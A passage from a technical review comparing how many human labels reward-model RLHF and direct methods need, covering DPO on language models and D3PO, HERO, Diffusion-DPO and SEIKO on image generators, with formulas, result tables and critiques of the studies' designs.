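The saving depends on how few features matter. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, consider a reward with d possible features, of which only k affect people's choices. Nobody knows in advance which ones they are. The measure of error is the average squared mistake in the predicted reward gaps. A method that estimates every feature has an error of order d/n, while the best method that looks for a few important ones has an error of order

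$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n}$$

With 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, reaching an error of 0.01 would take about 100,000 labels for the first method and 4,600 for the second, ignoring constants. Real rewards may depend on a larger share of the features. Shi and colleagues report that, in experiments by Yao and colleagues, an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of the features in a frozen pretrained network. At those proportions, by the same formula, the first method would need five to eight times as many labels as the second.

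A reward model has this advantage over DPO only when the reward is simpler than the best policy. Shi and colleagues construct such a case with two-token outputs. The part of the reward that depends on the first token involves only k of d features, and they fix the other part in advance to simplify the problem. The reward model's error can then be of order (k log d)/n, while no method of estimating DPO's policy can do better than order d/n.

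The lower bound on DPO's error holds only when n is at least of order d², or about a million labels for 1,000 features. The best result for the reward model requires searching every possible set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. For a practical method that penalises large weights, the paper proves only that the error is at most of order √(k log d/n).

| Method, with 1,000 features, 10 that matter and a million labels | Error, ignoring constants |
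|---|---|
| Reward model, exhaustive search | 0.00007 |
| Reward model, practical method | at most 0.008 |
| DPO | 0.001 |

In this range, the guarantee for the practical reward model is worse than DPO's, so the advantage is proven only for the exhaustive search. Yao and colleagues prove a faster rate for the practical method under an additional condition on the labelled pairs, and that rate would restore most of the advantage. The theorem also doesn't directly cover outputs of three or more tokens, although its authors expect the same effect there.

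They support this expectation with an experiment that trained GPT-2 Large either as an ordinary reward model or with DPO, using 1,000 to 9,000 labels from the public preference dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. When they compared the learned rewards, the ordinary reward model did better as labels became scarcer, for both overall quality and safety. This is direct evidence about label efficiency, but only for the learned rewards, not for the policies people would use.

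### When judging is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues make a broader argument that doesn't depend on counting features. In many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. In their example of a maze, you can learn to judge a route from some examples in which routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall are preferred to other routes. But learning to solve the maze from anywhere requires knowing the right direction in every cell.

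If judging responses is simpler than generating them, and neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model can learn to judge from few labels. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. The researchers prove that, under ideal conditions, a direct method restricted to the same policies as reinforcement learning would do as well as RLHF, but the only convenient way they know to impose that restriction is to train a reward model first.

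They tested the argument on OpenAI's Reddit summarization labels, using Pythia, a family of open language models. To make the comparison fair, they started the reward model and the policy from the same network, gave them the same labels and trained every policy with the DPO loss. In the direct version, they trained the policy on the human-labelled pairs. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries for each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair for the policy.

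The two-stage version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries, although both versions took the same number of training steps. It could also improve a policy that had already been through DPO, using a reward model trained on the same human labels, so DPO had evidently left some useful information in those labels unused. The experiment doesn't show how much the reward model reduced the number of labels needed, because it didn't measure how the gap changed with the number of labels.

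The researchers also tested several other explanations:

- **More training pairs.** Extra machine-labelled pairs might make the best policy easier to find. But nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely improved the win rate.
- **More varied labels.** Reward models might make better use of comparisons from many different sources. But the two-stage version still improved the DPO policy when all the original summaries came from one model and GPT-4o had labelled them.
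- **A better KL penalty.** Reinforcement learning might control the distance from the starting policy more effectively. But both versions used the same form of penalty in this experiment.
- **Better performance on unfamiliar outputs.** Ordinary reward models were indeed better than DPO's implicit rewards at picking good new summaries. But they were also better on held-out pairs like those in the training data, so unfamiliar outputs can't be the whole explanation.

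The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests rules out a contribution from the other factors. Their evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them is also indirect. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not clearly better. This fits their explanation, but a larger reward model might also do no better because the labels are too noisy or too few.

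### Assumptions that real networks break

Nika and colleagues' formulas don't give useful error estimates for a modern language model if d is its parameter count. For a policy with 8 billion parameters and 100,000 labels, √(d_P/n) is about 283, while the largest possible error on their scale is 1. Networks learn from far fewer labels than they have parameters because pretraining has already given them useful features and training tends to find simple solutions. A more realistic d would be the number of features that training relies on, which is much harder to measure.

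Counting parameters can even wrongly suggest that a small reward model needs fewer labels than a large one. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models generally improved faster as labels were added. Real networks also change their features during training, whereas Nika and colleagues and Yao and colleagues treat the features as fixed.

The theorem that RLHF and DPO give the same policy assumes that the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. They often share most of their architecture, but the reward model has a separate output layer and reads the whole response before scoring it. They may also differ greatly in size. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT. The theorem also assumes perfect optimization, but developers stop PPO early because the reward model's errors become more harmful as optimization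 continues. These errors could offset some or all of the reduction in labels that comes from learning a simpler reward.

Nearly all of these results assume that one Bradley–Terry reward describes everyone's choices. Swamy and colleagues call this assumption unreasonable for labels pooled from many people, although they use it for most of their analysis. When labelers want different things, the reward model and DPO's implicit reward are both too limited in Shi and colleagues' sense, because each gives every output a single score.

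## Image generation with hundreds or thousands of labels

Two direct methods for image generators, D3PO and HERO, improved results on narrow tasks with 512 to 10,000 human ratings. The counts are low largely because most of the tasks involve a single prompt. HERO also trains a small scoring network. Neither team tried an ordinary reward model on the same ratings. The closest comparison used simulated scores, and on images, training with a reward model made better use of them than a direct method did.

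### Why plain DPO runs out of memory

Nearly all of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. During pretraining, a program adds random noise to pictures in small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo each step. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually over 20 to 50 steps, guided by the prompt. Most such generators work on a compressed version of the picture (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Diffusion Models*). Each side shrinks by a factor of eight, so a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid. A decoder then turns the finished grid back into pixels.

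DPO needs the probability of a whole output. For a diffusion model, the probability of one path from noise to picture is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and training on that product usually means keeping the calculations for every step in memory at once. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced D3PO, reports that each step takes about 6 gigabytes, even when only small add-on matrices are being trained, and that a full path takes more than 100. The graphics cards used in the paper had 32 gigabytes each.

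### D3PO: every step as a separate choice

Yang and colleagues treat each denoising step as an action. The state s is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, and the action a is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next. Each step includes some fresh randomness, so two pictures that start from the same noise can end up quite different. A person compares the finished pictures, and the loss for step t is

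$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^c \mid s_t^c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^c \mid s_t^c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^r \mid s_t^r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^r \mid s_t^r)}\right)$$

where c marks the preferred picture and r the rejected one. This is the DPO loss with one step in place of the whole output, so only one step at a time has to fit in memory. The probabilities are easy to compute because each step is a normal distribution around the picture μ(s) that the network predicts, with variance σ_t²:

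$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{\lVert a - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s)\rVert^2 - \lVert a - \mu_\theta(s)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

Training therefore moves the network's predictions towards the steps that led to the preferred picture and away from those that led to the rejected one.

People can't judge the intermediate pictures, which look like static, so D3PO assumes that if the finished picture is better, every step that led to it was better too. Yang and colleagues compare this to game-playing programs that give credit to every move of a won game. With 20 steps, one human choice supplies 20 training terms, which they describe as using the data 20 times as fully. But all 20 terms repeat the same yes-or-no answer. If a picture won despite a bad early step, the loss reinforces that step too, and averaging out the mistake takes more labels.

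The derivation also has a gap, because Yang and colleagues leave the normalising term Z out of the formula for the best policy. Ordinary DPO can cancel Z because both outputs answer the same prompt. Leaving it out is harmless at the first step, since both pictures start from the same noise. From the second step on, the pictures differ, so their normalising terms differ, and the loss for the other 19 steps is an approximation.

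The D3PO paper also replaces the total reward that a picture earns with its expected value, and gives a bound on how much this changes the predicted preferences. The bound is loose, so the case for D3PO rests on its experiments. For example, suppose the expected rewards span 2 units and the actual total varies around its expectation with a variance of 0.1. The bound then guarantees, with 95% probability, that the predicted probabilities with and without the replacement differ by less than 0.99, when the largest possible difference is 1.

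### What D3PO achieved with its labels

The best-known experiment uses the prompt "1 hand", because Stable Diffusion often draws hands with the wrong number of fingers. In each of five rounds, the generator produced 1,000 pictures, seven from each starting noise, and a person marked the deformed ones, giving 5,000 ratings of single pictures in total. The method treats every unmarked picture as preferred to a marked one from the same group of seven, so a group with k deformed hands can yield k(7 − k) pairs, 12 at most. If 12% of hands are normal at the start, as Hiranaka and colleagues later measured, and the seven pictures vary independently, about 41% of the groups in the first round would contain only deformed hands and yield no pairs. The share of normal hands rose over the five rounds, though the tuned model still drew some deformed ones.

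To make a model's pictures safer, the researchers used 14 suggestive prompts, such as "provocative art", and collected 10,000 ratings over ten rounds of 1,000. One person marked unsafe pictures and another checked the marks, so the work took more human effort than 10,000 single ratings would. The tuned model consistently produced safe pictures. In a similar experiment with a model that draws anime characters, deformities fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

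The largest experiment was also the broadest. It aimed to make pictures match their prompts more closely, using 10,000 prompts about people, animals, art, outdoor scenes and more. In each of ten rounds, 16 people compared two pictures for each of 4,000 prompts, which comes to 40,000 comparisons. Five other people then judged pictures for 300 prompts from four versions of the generator:

| Version of the generator | Share of human votes | ImageReward score |
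|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 14.7% | 0.04 |
| Tuned to imitate the preferred pictures | 11.0% | 0.08 |
| Tuned with a reward-weighted loss | 18.7% | 0.17 |
| D3PO | 55.7% | 0.27 |

ImageReward is a reward model for pictures that other researchers trained on human comparisons. The reward-weighted version multiplies each picture's ordinary training loss by a reward. Yang and colleagues don't explain what that reward was trained on, and weighting a loss is a weaker way to use a reward than reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that D3PO can improve a generator on varied prompts with 40,000 human labels, but it provides little evidence of what a reward model could have done with the same labels.

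The main comparison between D3PO and reward-based methods involved no human labels. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion on prompts about 45 common animals to produce smaller image files, larger image files, or images with higher scores from an automatic aesthetics predictor. The reward-based methods received the exact score of each picture, while D3PO received only which of two pictures scored higher. D3PO did almost as well, which surprised the researchers. This is a good result for learning from comparisons, but the reward-based methods had a perfect reward from the start and didn't have to learn one from limited data. The simulated preferences also contained no human noise. The aesthetics predictor had been trained on more than 400,000 human ratings.

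Yang and colleagues argue in their introduction that a reward model for deformed characters would need a large set of normal and deformed pictures from the same prompts. By the end of the hand experiment, they had collected 5,000 rated pictures from one prompt. They could have trained a reward model on those ratings for comparison, but they don't report doing so.

### HERO, step by step

HERO was designed to get by with fewer ratings. Hiranaka and colleagues repeat the following cycle eight or nine times:

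1. The generator produces 64 pictures, or 128 for the hand task. A person marks each one good or bad, then picks the best of the good ones.
2. A small network learns to turn each picture's compressed version into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, so that good pictures lie near the best one and bad pictures lie further away.
3. Each picture's reward is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the best picture. The reward is 1 when the two point in the same direction and lower as they diverge.
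4. A version of PPO for diffusion models, called DDPO, adjusts the generator so that high-reward pictures become more probable.
5. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise behind the pictures that the person liked. About half of it starts near the best picture's noise and the rest near that of the other good ones.

In step 2, the network trains on groups of three pictures: the best one, a good one and a bad one. If d is a distance that grows as similarity falls, the loss is

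$$\max\{d(\text{best}, \text{good}) - d(\text{best}, \text{bad}) + 0.5,\ 0\}$$

The loss reaches zero once the good picture is at least 0.5 closer to the best picture than the bad one is. A batch of 64 ratings with 20 good pictures and 44 bad ones contains 880 such groups of best, good and bad pictures. These groups overlap heavily, much like the pairs from a ranking, so they aren't 880 independent labels.

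Step 5 works because a diffusion model's picture depends partly on the noise it starts from. For example, one noise pattern may tend to produce a single flower in the right place. The finished system keeps the favoured noise as well as the tuned network, so some of its success comes from choosing good starting points. Starting only near the best picture's noise was less stable, and on one task it succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the half-and-half mixture.

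With 1,152 ratings, the share of pictures with normal hands rose from 11.9% to 34.2%. The four other tasks used 512 ratings each. The table shows success rates in per cent, including those of several alternatives the team tested.

| Task | No tuning | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | Tuned on four chosen pictures | Tuned with a general reward model | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hand | 11.9 | 7.5 | 28 | – | 34.2 |
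| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 80.7 |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42.2 | 36.5 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 40.6 | 27.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 99.5 |

HERO did best on every task, but not always by much. For the mountains, a longer prompt was nearly as good and needed no ratings. The fourth column shows results for DreamBooth, a method that tunes the generator to imitate a few example pictures, in this case four that the evaluator chose from the first batch. DreamBooth brought about 70% of HERO's improvement for hands, but helped much less for the blue rose and the cat.

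The general reward model was PickScore, trained on 584,000 human comparisons of pictures made for all kinds of prompts. With no new labels, it doubled the success rate for the blue rose but made the mountain pictures worse. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest the mountain pictures got worse because people usually prefer landscapes without a window frame. A reward model that has learned average taste can be wrong for an unusual request, however many labels it was trained on. This is the paper's best argument for collecting new labels.

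Rating a picture is also much quicker than comparing two long answers. HERO's evaluators took about half a second to rate each picture and up to ten seconds to choose the best of a batch. At that speed, the 1,152 ratings for hands took about 11 minutes, and 512 take about five. At half a second each, 100,000 ratings would take about 14 hours. The half-second applies to faults visible at a glance, and judging whether a picture matches a long prompt would presumably take longer.

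### A reward network inside a direct method

By this report's definition, HERO comes very close to training a reward model, because steps 2 and 3 train a separate network on human ratings and use it to score pictures. Hiranaka and colleagues present HERO as a way to avoid training one. The network isn't especially small compared with other reward models. The last layer of its embedding network has almost 17 million weights, while the smallest reward models that Gao and colleagues tested on text had 3 million parameters in total.

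An ordinary reward model saves labels mainly by scoring large numbers of outputs that nobody has looked at. HERO's network scores only pictures that a person has just rated, so every picture used to tune the generator still needs a rating. The network converts these "good" or "bad" ratings into a finer scale, on which a good picture that closely resembles the best one scores higher than one that was barely good enough.

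The team used the narcissus task to measure how much the learned scores contribute. Every version received 512 ratings, and the team judged 200 pictures from each tuned generator.

| Reward for each picture | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 40% |
| Similarity to good pictures, without a trained embedding | 76% |
| 1 for good, 0 for bad | 78% |
| Similarity to the average good picture, trained embedding | 82% |
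| Similarity to the best picture, trained embedding (HERO) | 91% |

The third row is strictly a direct method, because it uses the human ratings themselves in the tuning. It achieved about three quarters of HERO's improvement, and learning a reward from the same 512 ratings added another 13 percentage points. That gap is too large to come from the choice of 200 test pictures alone, but the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs in this experiment. The full version also used slightly more human information, because its rewards depend on which picture the evaluator called the best. With those reservations, the experiment supports learning a reward even when labels are this scarce.

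### How solid is the fourfold saving?

HERO's main claim is that it needs only 1,152 ratings to fix hands, less than a quarter of D3PO's 5,000, for practically the same result (34.2% and 33.3% normal). Hiranaka and colleagues didn't run D3PO themselves because it needs so much feedback. They took its success rate from the earlier paper, which shows the hand results only as a curve.

So different people judged the two methods, and they may have been more or less strict. HERO's evaluators required exactly five fingers, exactly one thumb and a physically possible pose, while Yang and colleagues mention only deformed and normal hands. A small difference in standards could move either rate by several points. D3PO's curve might also have come close to its final value well before the 5,000th rating. The saving shrinks a little if choosing the best picture counts as extra work. Hiranaka and colleagues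 estimate that those choices bring HERO's total to the equivalent of 1,332 ratings, which reduces the saving from 4.3 times to about 3.8.

Their authors describe both methods as direct, so even a well-established fourfold saving wouldn't show that direct methods need fewer labels than reward models.

On the other four tasks, three people each guided one training run and then judged the results of every method for that run. This is reasonable for personal taste, but outside judges would have been better for counting roses. After eight rounds of choosing pictures, an evaluator may be lenient towards pictures that resemble their favourites, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which method produced which picture. The results also varied between runs. For the black cat, the standard deviation across the three runs was 13 points, compared with an average advantage of about 30 points over DreamBooth.

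These tasks were within the generator's reach from the beginning. Hiranaka and colleagues say that HERO makes successful pictures more frequent and isn't meant to produce kinds of pictures that the model never made before. Untuned Stable Diffusion already got the blue rose right about one time in three, so someone who wanted a single such picture could simply generate a few and choose. Raising the success rate from 35% to 81% also requires little movement away from the starting policy. The smallest KL divergence that could achieve it is

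$$0.807 \log\frac{0.807}{0.354} + 0.193 \log\frac{0.193}{0.646} \approx 0.43$$

The actual change to the generator was probably larger. Still, the text experiments described earlier involved divergences of 5 to 10, and a much smaller improvement should take fewer labels.

What HERO learns from one prompt can carry over to related ones. In the mountain task, one evaluator preferred green scenery and another preferred snow, and the model tuned on each evaluator's feedback kept that preference for a new prompt about a hiker. In another test, the team tuned the generator on a single suggestive prompt, which raised the share of safe pictures on D3PO's 14 safety prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%. According to the abstract, this kind of task takes about 500 ratings, whereas Yang and colleagues collected 10,000 ratings directly on those 14 prompts.

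### Narrow tasks and broad ones

Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, uses labels directly, like D3PO, but aims to improve pictures for any prompt. It also handles the memory problem differently. The exact probability of a finished picture can't practically be computed, because countless paths could lead to it, so Diffusion-DPO replaces it with a lower limit called the evidence lower bound. That bound splits into one term per denoising step, so a trainer can work on a few steps at a time. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, reports that Wallace and colleagues tuned the larger generator SDXL on the public Pick-a-Pic comparisons. The tuned model's pictures were more appealing and followed prompts better than those from both the original SDXL and a bigger version with an extra refinement network.

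According to *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), the second version of Pick-a-Pic has 851,293 pairs after removing ties (roughly 12%). These pairs cover 58,960 different prompts, an average of about 14 pairs per prompt. The method with the largest dataset therefore uses far fewer labels per prompt than HERO.

| Project | Human labels | Prompts used for tuning | Labels per prompt |
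|---|---|---|---|
| HERO, blue rose | 512 ratings | 1 | 512 |
| HERO, hands | 1,152 ratings | 1 | 1,152 |
| D3PO, hands | 5,000 ratings | 1 | 5,000 |
| D3PO, safety | 10,000 ratings | 14 | 714 |
| D3PO, matching the prompt | 40,000 comparisons | 10,000 | 4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 851,293 comparisons | 58,960 | 14 |

Every method in this table trains without a reward model, at least according to its authors, so the presence or absence of one can't explain why their label totals differ by a factor of more than 1,600. Methods with larger totals generally cover a wider range of prompts. The method and the difficulty of the task matter too, since D3PO used ten times as many ratings for one hand prompt as HERO did for one rose prompt.

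Reward-based methods also differ in the range of prompts they train on. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) note that earlier reinforcement learning on image generators used small sets of prompts. DPOK tuned a separate model for each prompt, and DDPO's prompts covered 45 animals and three activities. Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion on about 1.5 million prompts from real users, using ImageReward to score the images. People preferred the tuned model's images to the original model's 80.3% of the time.

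ImageReward was trained on 137,000 human comparisons, less than a sixth of the number that Diffusion-DPO used. Tuning with it used about 11 prompts for each of those comparisons and needed no new labels. Judged by dataset size alone, the reward-model approach needed fewer labels here, but the projects tuned different generators and neither figure is a measured minimum. Other image reward models used more labels. PickScore was trained on 584,000 comparisons, and the survey describes another model trained on 798,090 human choices between 433,760 pairs of images.

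### The same scores with and without a reward model

In *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared several methods using the same amount of feedback for each. They tuned Stable Diffusion to make more attractive pictures, using the aesthetics predictor from D3PO's experiments in place of a human judge. The predictor scored each picture, which provides more information than a good-or-bad label.

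Their own method, SEIKO, learns a reward model as it goes. In each round, the current generator produces new pictures and the judge scores them. SEIKO then fits a reward model to all the scores collected so far, together with an estimate of where that model is uncertain. Next it tunes the generator to maximise

$$\hat r(x) + \hat g(x)$$

where r̂ is the predicted reward and ĝ is the uncertainty, minus KL penalties for moving away from the original generator and from the previous round's. The uncertainty bonus sends the generator towards kinds of pictures that the judge hasn't scored yet. The penalties keep it from drifting into pictures that no longer look natural. The judge isn't needed again until the next round.

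Every method could ask for 15,360 scores. SEIKO spread them over four rounds of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192.

| Method | Use of the scores | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a reward model | Directly, as rewards | 6.13 ± 0.33 |
| Reward model fitted once | On pictures from the original generator | 7.22 ± 0.18 |
| Reward model refitted each round, no bonus or penalty for change between rounds | On pictures from the changing generator | 6.24 ± 0.28 |
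| SEIKO, best version | On pictures from the changing generator | 8.17 ± 0.33 |

Even the simplest reward model, fitted once, did better than using the scores directly. PPO could use each score only for the picture it was given to, while the reward model could also score new pictures. Tuning could also trace the predicted reward back through the network to find which changes would raise it, which is impossible with a score from a person. A later tutorial, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), gives the separation of reward learning from tuning as one of the two main reasons for SEIKO's efficiency, along with the uncertainty bonus.

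A reward model alone wasn't always enough to beat PPO, and the advantage came from using it carefully. The version that refitted its reward model each round, but had neither the bonus nor the penalty, did about as well as PPO. Uehara and colleagues also tested the methods on protein sequences, with 2,000 simulated measurements of fluorescence. The method that fitted its reward model only once scored 3.66 and PPO scored 3.63, a difference within the margin of error, while SEIKO scored 3.87.

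It is uncertain how far this applies to human labels, because the simulated judge may be much easier to imitate than a person. It is a simple network on top of image features from CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. PPO is also a direct method that uses labels fairly inefficiently. D3PO or HERO might have done better with the same number of labels, but neither was in the comparison.

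The reward model that SEIKO learns starts with no scores and receives at most 15,360. That is about 13 times HERO's budget for hands, three times D3PO's, and less than a sixth of the 100,000 that Hiranaka and colleagues say a reward model typically requires. They describe SEIKO as relying on reward functions trained from extensive feedback datasets, but this is true only of the simulated judge, which was trained on 400,000 ratings and stands in for people.

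A fair test on human labels would be easy to run. Someone could train a small classifier on HERO's 512 ratings of blue roses to separate good pictures from bad, then tune the generator against its scores with a KL penalty. Outside judges would compare the result with HERO's. At half a second per rating, collecting the labels for ten such runs would take less than an hour. Neither the D3PO paper nor the HERO paper includes this comparison, and it would do more to settle the question for narrow tasks than more comparisons with Pick-a-Pic would.

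### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Newer direct methods for general image quality still use large datasets. *Linear-DPO* (2026) calls Pick-a-Pic the standard dataset and compares its new loss with earlier ones on Stable Diffusion and SDXL. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization* does much the same with a different loss. These comparisons show which loss performs better on one large set of labels, but not how each would perform with a tenth as many.

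*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) gathers all the pictures for each repeated prompt into a list and trains on the whole list, whereas earlier methods treated each pair as an independent example. This requires no new human work and is consistent with the earlier evidence from InstructGPT that pairs sharing a prompt are partly redundant.

Machine-made comparisons can also replace some human labels. *RPO* (2025) trained with Diffusion-DPO on 200,000 human comparisons and, separately, on a mixture of 100,000 human and 100,000 machine-made ones, and reports that the mixture performed comparably. However, the machine-made comparisons came from other models that had themselves been trained on human data.

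*SAIL* (2026) claims in its full title to align diffusion models with minimal human feedback. It starts from the problem that labels collected in advance become outdated. It cites methods in which a DPO-tuned model scores its own new outputs using its implicit reward, and describes this as especially attractive for images, where good preference data are hard to collect. These methods train no separate reward model, but they reduce the need for human labels in the same way a reward model does, by scoring images that nobody has rated.

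## Language models trained both ways on the same labels

DPO did better than RLHF in the first trials that gave both methods the same labels, but RLHF did slightly better in the larger trials that followed. Most of these trials used only one dataset size, so they measure a difference in quality, not how many labels either method could save. In the broadest trial, DPO might have needed roughly one and a half to three times as many labels to match RLHF, though that estimate depends on very small differences.

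### The DPO paper's own trials

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using the human labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Both policies started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the DPO policy's summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the PPO policy. They had barely tuned DPO's β, so they thought DPO might do better still.

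The DPO policy also did better on news articles, which neither policy had trained on. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO's, even though PPO could also train on extra Reddit posts that had no labels.

For dialogue, the researchers compared DPO with having a reward model pick the best of 128 answers to each question. DPO did about as well or better, and it had to generate only one answer. They chose this comparison because they had no working RLHF policy. A public model that others had trained with PPO on the same Anthropic dataset was no better than an untuned base model with any prompt or sampling setting they tried.

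The film review experiment compared several methods over 22 training runs, measuring each policy's true reward and KL divergence. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, which started from the small GPT-2 Large and had little training. But DPO also beat a version of PPO that received exact scores from the sentiment classifier. That version had nothing to learn from labels, so its lower reward must have come from the optimization. The result is therefore evidence that PPO is hard to run well, but it is little evidence of how much either method learns from a label.

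### Larger trials in 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result with Llama 2 7B and the 170,000 comparisons in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's answers 42% of the time and the DPO policy's 30%, and called the rest ties.

They also tested iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and the policy trains on the new pairs with the DPO loss. On a separate reward model used only for evaluation, DPO scored 0.61, iterative DPO 0.68 and PPO 0.72. More than half of PPO's lead over DPO may therefore have come from using a reward model to label new answers, rather than from PPO itself.

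Their second human dataset, SafeRLHF, has more than 30,000 expert comparisons for helpfulness and safety. They used the helpfulness label when both answers were safe and the safety label otherwise. Separate evaluation models then judged each policy, with helpfulness measured relative to a model from the dataset's publishers:

| Policy, from Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
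| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

DPO became safer as Xu and colleagues removed labels. Pairs of unsafe answers may do harm because DPO learns to prefer one unsafe answer to another. Removing the pairs of safe answers made the policy less helpful, since those were the pairs with helpfulness labels. In their main comparison, they reported the last DPO version in the table, which is the safest but far from the most helpful. The version before it was more helpful than the first PPO policy. PPO still did best overall and needed no filtering.

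Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tested more datasets and skills. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and trained it both ways on five preference datasets. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 labels and used the same labels for both methods. During PPO training, the model also generated new answers, but only to prompts from the same dataset. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks covering facts, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model scored 56.8.

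| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Website votes | 60,908 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers | 20,465 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | Crowdworkers | 60,908 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Machine | 60,908 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Machine | 60,908 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant 0.7 points on average, but by only 0.1 points on Anthropic's human labels. PPO's lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3 points), while DPO was 2.5 points ahead in truthfulness. With Llama 3 8B as the base model and the UltraFeedback labels, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1.

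The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. It scored 58.0 with 9,270 labels from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings for several qualities, and 58.1 with 158,530 labels from Anthropic. The Chatbot Arena labels made the model worse with either method, mainly by making it less safe, and a larger Arena dataset from 2024 lowered DPO's average further.

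### How many labels the gap is worth

A lead of 0.7 points could mean a large or a small saving in labels, depending on how quickly each method improves as labels are added. Ivison and colleagues also trained DPO on larger versions of three datasets. On StackExchange, DPO gained 1.1 points when the number of labels rose from 60,908 to 500,000. With 60,908 labels, PPO led DPO by 0.6 points. If DPO gains the same amount each time the number of labels doubles, it would have needed roughly 192,000 labels to match PPO's score with 60,908.

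| Dataset | DPO's gain with more labels | PPO's lead at 60,908 | Labels DPO would need to match PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 1.1 points with 500,000 | 0.6 points | 192,000 (3.2 times as many) |
| Nectar | 0.8 points with 180,099 | 0.3 points | 91,000 (1.5 times) |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | 0.3 points with 158,530 | 0.1 points | 84,000 (1.4 times) |

Results on UltraFeedback are similar. DPO scored between 57.3 and 58.1 when trained on each of three subsets of 10,000 pairs and 61.0 when trained on the full set, a gain of 1.1 to 1.4 points per doubling of the data. PPO's lead of 1.2 points would therefore equal the gain from about twice as many labels. The subsets weren't random samples, though, because each used answers from only one group of models (strong, middling or weak).

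These estimates are uncertain. Because the scores are rounded, the actual lead on Anthropic's data could be twice as large or zero, and another training run might change any of the scores by a few tenths of a point. The estimates also apply to datasets of 60,000 labels or more, and the gap could be quite different at 1,000. Still, they make it unlikely that either method had a tenfold advantage in these trials.

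Giving the reward model more labels didn't produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues trained a second 13-billion-parameter reward model on about 260,000 labels from UltraFeedback and five other datasets. Its score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8, and it was better at picking the best of 16 answers. But the PPO policy trained against it averaged 61.6, compared with 62.2 for the one trained with UltraFeedback alone. Increasing the size of the UltraFeedback reward model to 70 billion parameters, without adding labels, raised the average to 62.8. The added labels came from datasets that had given DPO lower scores, so more labels of the same quality as UltraFeedback's might still help.

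The closest evidence for smaller datasets is Shi and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, in which ordinary reward models did better than DPO's implicit reward as labels became scarcer. Every model fitted at least 85% of its training pairs, so DPO's weaker results didn't come from a failure to learn its training labels. But the experiment compared only rewards, so it doesn't show how many fewer labels RLHF as a whole would need. Training policies with both methods on different-sized subsets of the same dataset would give a better answer.

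### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar answers

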